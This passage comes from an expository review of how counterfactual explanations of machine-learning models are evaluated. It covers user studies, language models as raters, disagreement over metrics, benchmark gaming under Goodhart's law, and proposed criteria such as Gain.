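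The task also favours large edits. Somebody who wants a program to recognise a 5 has good reason to draw a very clear one, and no need to find the network's decision boundary. Delaney and colleagues write that people prefer such counterfactuals, but the students only made them and never chose between them and the machine's. Cai and colleagues had 1,150 people draw objects for a classifier. When it failed to recognise a drawing, seeing other people's drawings of the same object improved participants' self-rated understanding, but seeing similar drawings of different objects, which served as counterfactuals, did not.

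### Language models as judges

User studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask language models to rate counterfactuals instead. To test this approach, Domnich, Välja and colleagues collected human ratings in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They wrote 30 scenarios, most of them based on the output of real generation methods, and 206 people rated each one on eight qualities, including satisfaction, feasibility, fairness and trust. After removing ten unreliable respondents, they averaged the ratings and sorted them into low, medium and high.

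Without any training on the ratings, GPT-4 predicted them correctly 63% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. Two Llama models reached 85% after training on four-fifths of the ratings. That test was fairly easy, because the models had often seen the same scenario during training, with its ratings for other qualities. When Domnich and colleagues kept six scenarios out of the training, the best model reached 81%.

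That average includes some easy questions, such as understandability, which the trained model got right every time. The researchers had written every scenario to be understandable, so none had a low rating. The model was right about trust only 50% of the time, no better than before training. Trust here meant believing that the suggested change would bring about the desired outcome, so it is close to a reader's estimate of validity. These percentages are all rough because there were only six test scenarios.

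Two later studies reached opposite conclusions about language-model judges. Wang and colleagues, who developed the rewriting method iFlip, had three people and three language models rate counterfactuals for ten news articles. Agreement between people and models was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) studied how quantization, which compresses a language model by storing its weights less precisely, affects the model's explanations of its own answers. Forty-eight people rated how trustworthy and coherent the explanations were. The language-model judges mostly agreed with each other, but their ratings correlated weakly or even negatively with people's, especially for counterfactuals, and none of the correlations was significant.

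The size of the differences probably explains much of this. People gave iFlip's counterfactuals 5.13 out of 6 for satisfaction, compared with 2.93 and 2.67 for the two older methods, and the judges also put iFlip far ahead. Compressing a model lowered people's ratings of its counterfactuals by only 1.3%, so there was little for a judge to detect. Even in the iFlip study, the judges ranked the two older methods in the opposite order from people on all three qualities they rated, though by small margins. A language model may therefore be good enough to reject a bad method, but a researcher choosing between two similar ones still needs to ask people.

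The studies all used older models as judges, and current ones may match people's judgments better. Domnich and colleagues point out another risk, which a better judge would not remove. If researchers optimize counterfactuals for a judge's scores, the results may score higher without being more useful to people.

### How far to trust ratings

A judge that predicted human ratings perfectly would reproduce their faults. One fault is that people seem to rate an explanation as a whole, even when researchers ask about separate qualities. In Domnich and colleagues' survey, ratings for every pair of qualities were significantly correlated, except complexity and fairness. In Liedeker and colleagues' study, a single underlying factor accounted for 74.1% of the variation in the five ratings, even though one of them was for the accuracy of the model's prediction, not for the explanation. A high rating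 for plausibility may therefore mean only that people liked the explanation in general.

A more serious fault is that raters can't see what the model relies on. In the harbour example, people would surely rate the redrawn ship above the ferry with a mark added, even though the classifier relied mostly on the mark. Adding more raters wouldn't correct this, because they wouldn't know about the mark's role either.

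Ratings are much better evidence about things that people do know, such as their own circumstances. No data set could have told the lender that one person would need a new job to earn 20% more. For advice, it matters whether people find a change acceptable, since they are unlikely to attempt one that they don't. (Whether users should define explanation quality in general is more controversial.)

Testing people on a task avoids some of these faults, but the choice of task affects the result. Players of the Alien Zoo could do well by remembering the last counterfactual and feeding the aliens that diet in the next round. A diet only slightly different from their own would be easier to remember, so the closest counterfactuals might have helped them play without teaching them the rule. Players with larger packs did no better on the quiz about the plants, which is consistent with this. To test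 whether players had learned the rule, researchers could stop the feedback after several rounds and ask them to predict how the pack would respond to diets they had never seen.

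## Why is there no agreed score of quality?

Researchers who evaluate explanations don't agree on which properties to measure, let alone how to combine them. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 362 publications on scoring explanations of all kinds and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. It also compared 30 recent reviews. One judged explanations by faithfulness alone, while two others used a list of twelve properties. A 2024 review by Bayrak and Bach covered only counterfactuals and still found 66 metrics.

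In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) describes the usual way of grouping tests of explanations, which Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017. Experts carry out real tasks in application-grounded tests, while laypeople carry out simplified ones in human-grounded tests. Functionally grounded tests use formulas instead of people, and they include all the standard scores for validity, closeness and realism. Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines for choosing among the scores for counterfactuals, except that validity should be checked.

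### Nothing to compare with

A score would be easy to test if researchers had a set of explanations known to be correct. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that this would require knowing how the model reached its decisions, which is what the explanations are supposed to reveal. In the harbour example, somebody who sees a white mark added to a ferry can't tell whether the classifier relies on the mark or the generation method has gone wrong. A wrong guess could lead them to distrust a good model or keep trusting a bad one.

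Counterfactuals are easier to evaluate than most other explanations. Anyone with access to the model can check whether a counterfactual is valid, and for small problems researchers can find the nearest valid one, as Mayne and colleagues did. But someone has to choose the distance that defines "nearest", and even then candidates can tie, as A and B do under L1.

### Proxies as targets

Researchers therefore use proxies, but a proxy can stop working once people aim for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how this can happen without cheating. Suppose researchers test a score on existing methods and find that it tracks quality well. If inventors then design new methods to do well on that score, those methods may differ from the ones tested, and the earlier result may not apply to them.

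Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how far a score can rise without any improvement in the explanations. They studied explanations that highlight the important words in a text. One common score is the amount of confidence the model loses when the highlighted words are deleted. Hsia and colleagues added a component that recognises texts with deleted words and makes the model's confidence in them drop sharply. The model's predictions for ordinary film reviews and the words highlighted in those reviews stayed the same, but one method's score rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with this component, while the best method scored 0.38 without it.

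Optimizing a score doesn't always ruin it. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a search for the words to highlight that do best on two such scores. The highlights it found also did well on three of four related scores. Random highlighting did best on the fourth, which suggests a fault in that score. However, all six scores are based on the idea that changing important words should change the prediction, so agreement among them is weak evidence that any of them measures quality.

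### Three purposes, three rankings

Even a score that nobody could game would have to suit a purpose, and people use explanations for different purposes. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had used explanations in a recent project, allowing several answers. Of the respondents, 58.8% wanted to understand patterns in data, 58.8% wanted to increase trust, and 52.9% wanted to find faults in a model, while only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations.

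Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for the person affected: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one. The loan candidates rank differently under each aim. Candidate A raises income from 32 to 40, B raises income to 36 and cuts debts from 10 to 6, and C is the past applicant with an income of 55 and debts of 12.

Suppose the lender wrote that the applicant's debts were too high, and that this applicant finds it three times as hard to cut debts by $1,000 as to earn $1,000 more. We can use the lender's stated reason to rank the counterfactuals for contesting the decision, and the difficulty of each change to rank them for obtaining the loan.

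| Purpose | Best to worst | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the model | B, A, C | B involves both of the features that the model uses. A leaves out debts. From C, a reader might conclude that higher debts help. |
| Contest the stated reason | C, A, B | C is a real person who had higher debts and got a loan. A has the same debts as the applicant but is hypothetical. B has lower debts, which fits the lender's reason. |
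| Obtain the loan | A, B, C | The effort is 8 for A, 16 for B and 23 for C. |

The friend with an income of 50 and debts of 25, whom the lender would refuse, illustrates the first row. Someone who has seen only A would probably expect an approval, since 50 is well above 40, while someone who has seen B at least has a reason to ask about the debts.

A single score ranks the candidates in one order, so it can match only one of these rows. Even knowing the purpose isn't always enough to determine which candidate is best. If the applicant complains that the lender recorded an income of 40 as 32, A becomes the best candidate for contesting the decision, because it shows that correcting the mistake would reverse the decision.

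### Keep the scores as minimum conditions

One response is to drop the single score and treat validity, closeness and realism as conditions that any counterfactual should meet. A computer can check them on thousands of inputs with little computation, and other researchers can repeat the calculation. *CEL* comes close to this position by reporting the scores side by side and letting the choice of method depend on the application.

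Such checks find real failures. *CEL* includes AReS, a method that looks for one change that works for a whole population. On the Adult census data, that change was valid for only 17% of people.

An experiment by Kinjo shows why each condition needs its own check. Kinjo's method produces many candidate counterfactuals for a model that predicts a number, and one way to choose a counterfactual is to average them. In a simulation with two features, the average was closer than any of the alternatives to both the original input and the training data. But its squared error was 3.65, and anything above 0.25 counted as a failure. The good candidates lay along a curve, and the average of points on a curve can fall far from it.

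Minimum conditions need thresholds, but researchers have agreed on very few. A realism threshold at the median density would reject about half of real people, and one based on unmarked harbour photographs would reject the ferry with the mark. A defender can answer that a condition only has to exclude bad counterfactuals, not find the best one. That answer is convincing for validity, because the model itself determines the threshold, but much less so for closeness and realism, where somebody has to choose one.

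### Replace the scores

In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann, Müller and Montavon object that researchers have focused too narrowly on picture quality and small changes, and they would replace the standard scores for images. If a classifier rates a photographed face as almost equally likely to be smiling or serious, the smallest change that tips the decision may be a faint combination of unrelated pixels. Bender and colleagues would rather change the mouth decisively and leave the rest of the face alone, even if the change is larger.

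Their three criteria come from a list that Swartout and Moore drew up in 1993 for expert systems, an older kind of AI program. Fidelity means that the explanation describes what the model really does. Understandability means that the intended reader can take it in. Sufficiency means that it contains enough information to act on. Bender and colleagues measure these criteria only on counterfactuals that changed the decision:

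- For fidelity, they train a new network to imitate the model and count how many of the changed decisions also change there. Where they know which of two features matters more to the model, they also check whether it changes as often as it should.
- For understandability, they calculate sparsity = 1 − (average of the smaller changes / largest change).
- For sufficiency, they make two counterfactuals for the same image and calculate diversity = 1 − cos(Δ₁, Δ₂).

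Δ₁ and Δ₂ list the changes that the two counterfactuals make to recognisable properties, such as smiling or hair colour. For photographs, another network estimates these properties. If a counterfactual changes smiling by 0.8 and three other properties by 0.1 each, its sparsity is 1 − 0.1/0.8, or 0.88. If it changed all four by 0.1, its sparsity would be 0. Sparsity depends only on the relative sizes of the changes, so a large change to the smile alone gets the same sparsity as a slight one. Diversity is 0 if both counterfactuals change the same properties in the same proportions, and 1 if they change unrelated properties.

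They also report the share of errors that disappear after a simulated user corrects the training data, which they call Gain:

Gain = (accuracy after correction − accuracy before) / error rate before

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, Gain is 50%.

Bender and colleagues, who developed SCE, use artificial pictures of a square on a plain background in one of their tests. The classifier should judge how bright the square is, but it learned to rely on the brightness of the background, which usually matches the square's in the training pictures.

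| Method | Decisions changed | Confirmed by the imitation | Sparsity | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 92.0% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 87.9% | 1.6% | −3.3% |
| SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 95.4% | 95.5% | 93.4% |

SCE is clearly the most useful method here, but ACE scores best on two of the new measures, although it changed hardly any decisions and removed no errors. Leaving out failures distorts the new measures just as it distorts average distances.

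Bender and colleagues also switched off parts of SCE one at a time. Switching off the part that makes counterfactuals differ from each other cut diversity to 7.4%, but Gain only to 89.9%. Switching off the image generator that keeps the pictures realistic cut Gain to 32.8%. For this task, realism was much more important than diversity, although the new scheme has a separate score for diversity but not for realism.

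*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, an October 2026 paper by Bender and a partly different team, omits the usual scores, including FID, LPIPS, face-recognition similarity and pixel distance. The researchers object that scores such as FID measure a set of images instead of a single explanation. They object to distance because an edit can score well by spreading many slight changes over the picture, from which the user learns nothing, whereas a readable counterfactual changes one thing clearly.

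They also acknowledge that their own criteria have limits. Because networks calculate the scores, a noise pattern that fools every network trained on the same data could do well on every criterion. They therefore give most weight to Gain, then to a random selection of images that readers can inspect, and least to the criteria, which they call necessary but not sufficient.

Their results on a hair-colour classifier support that order. A second classifier confirmed 96.5% of the decisions that SCE changed, compared with 82.7% for their new method, DiDAE. But DiDAE had the higher Gain, 35.5% against 23.4%, and SCE often painted masks and textures onto the faces.

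Those masks are also the best argument against dropping realism scores, because a good score should have detected them. The researchers still require a counterfactual to be a realistic image, but leave readers to judge this by eye. Gain has weaknesses too. With the same generation method, it fell from 32.7% to 20.9% in one comparison on the hair-colour task when the teacher labelled each type of change once instead of labelling every picture. DiME's Gain on the pictures of squares was 9.3% in the 2025 paper and 69.1% in the October 2026 paper. The experiments weren't identical, but differences this large make Gain figures from separate papers hardly comparable.

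The researchers acknowledge that Gain is coarse and depends on the teacher. They argue that meaningless noise can't inflate it, because the classifier learns nothing from such noise, and they propose a blinded study in which people would judge unselected images. More fundamentally, Gain measures how well explanations help somebody repair a model, which is no use to a refused applicant.

### Let people set the standard

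Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that only 21% had been tested with users. They complain that the usual scores rest on intuition. For instance, a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to one with 2 rooms, but makes no sense to a buyer. They want researchers to choose formulas based on experiments with people.

Sparsity is another of their examples. Researchers agree that a counterfactual should change few features, but the number they recommend ranges from one or two to thirty. Förster and colleagues varied the number in a series of user studies, and people rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. A sparsity score puts A, with one change, ahead of B, with two, but these ratings suggest that people would prefer B.

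Keane and colleagues don't want to abolish formulas. They want experiments to find out which distance best matches people's judgements, how many changes people can take in, and whether people notice unrealistic counterfactuals. In the meantime, they recommend a provisional set of scores, including L1 and L2 distance, the local outlier factor and this one:

relative distance = mean distance to the counterfactuals / mean distance to the nearest real cases of the other class

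The approved applicant nearest to the refused one has an income of 42 and debts of 11, and is at an L1 distance of 11. A therefore scores 8/11, or 0.73, and C scores 25/11, or 2.27. Keane and colleagues say that researchers still have to test whether counterfactuals with lower scores are better.

One difficulty is deciding whose judgement should set the standard. Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals. People with experience of explanation methods tended to prefer a different method from people without it. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings also vary with the task and with people's cultural background. Stefanowski proposes better-designed studies, with a pilot and questions that check the accuracy of people's answers. This would reduce careless answers, but it can't give people knowledge of how a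 model works.

### Does a weak correlation refute a score?

Most of the scores that Liedeker and colleagues tested hardly predicted people's ratings, and they concluded that researchers need metrics based more directly on human perception. Whether a weak correlation with those ratings counts against a score depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Validity is a fact about the model. Suppose a lender tells the refused applicant that an income of 37 would have been enough, and a hundred people rate this above candidate A because the raise is smaller. The difference between income and debts would be 27, so the lender would still refuse. The ratings would reflect people's preferences, but they wouldn't make the counterfactual valid. A low correlation between validity and ratings would be a reason to distrust the ratings as a measure of accuracy.

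Closeness is different because its use rests on a claim about people. The distance is simple arithmetic, but researchers report it because they assume that smaller changes are easier to understand or carry out, and people's ratings or choices can be evidence against that assumption. Choudhury and colleagues found that people preferred the counterfactual that was closer according to their personal weights, which is good evidence against using one distance for everybody.

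Realism lies between the two. Whether an input could occur is a fact about the world, and a layperson may judge it badly. An experienced loan officer's opinion would be much better evidence. A weak correlation with lay ratings therefore neither refutes nor supports a realism score, which still needs some other test.

### Test methods on models that researchers understand

A fourth approach is to create the missing ground truth. Stefanowski calls for more data sets with known correct explanations, including artificial ones. He cites an experiment by Guidotti in which methods that explain decisions with rules failed to find all the features in the known rules as the number of features grew.

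Planting a pattern in the data doesn't establish what a correct explanation is, because the model may not use the pattern. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that if a network trained on artificial data ignores the planted feature, an explanation that leaves it out is correct. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) describes an example in which the supposed ground truth gave features the same importance for every input, which didn't match the trained network's decision boundary.

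*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) proposes comparing counterfactuals with a known causal model of the data. This is a good way to test whether a counterfactual gives sound advice, but a poor way to test whether it is faithful to the model being explained. In the hospital example, a counterfactual that removes the cough would score badly, even though it correctly describes a model that relies on coughs.

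*AttributionLab* avoids the problem by using networks that researchers design themselves, so they know which features matter. The invented lender is a very simple model of this kind. A compromise is to plant a shortcut in ordinary photographs and check that the classifier responds to it. For the October 2026 paper, the researchers selected training photographs so that jets of water appeared with fireboats but not with lifeboats. Their method then ranked the 6,144 features in a dictionary by how often changing each one altered the classifier's decision. The water jet came first, with 92 confirmed changes. A preliminary calculation had predicted 309 changes for another feature, but only 4 were confirmed when the researchers generated the images and ran the classifier on them.

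Success on models with planted shortcuts doesn't prove that a method works, because such models may be too easy and the method may still miss shortcuts in a model with thousands of subtle ones. But if a method can't find a shortcut that researchers planted, nobody should rely on it to find an unknown one. Knowing a model's mechanism also doesn't settle every comparison between explanations. The invented lender's rule is completely known, and both A and B describe it correctly, so the choice between them depends only on the applicant's purpose.

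### What researchers do now

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three major machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of 25. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% tested faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined a goal for explanations and only 11% included a user study.

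People working outside the conferences don't agree on how to judge quality either. Of the 34 people in the survey, 44.1% said not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem, and 23.5% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. About three-quarters still found explanations moderately or significantly helpful, although people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer.

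Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to agree on goals and tests before inventing more methods. They argue against waiting for standards to emerge later, even though deep learning's successful methods came before its theory. Deep learning, they say, had a clear sign of progress in its increasingly accurate predictions, and research on explanations has no such sign. They propose that researchers specify whom an explanation is for, what it should help that person do, and which claims about it a test could prove wrong. A lender could claim, for example, that applicants who follow its advice within six months will get a loan, and then count how many do.
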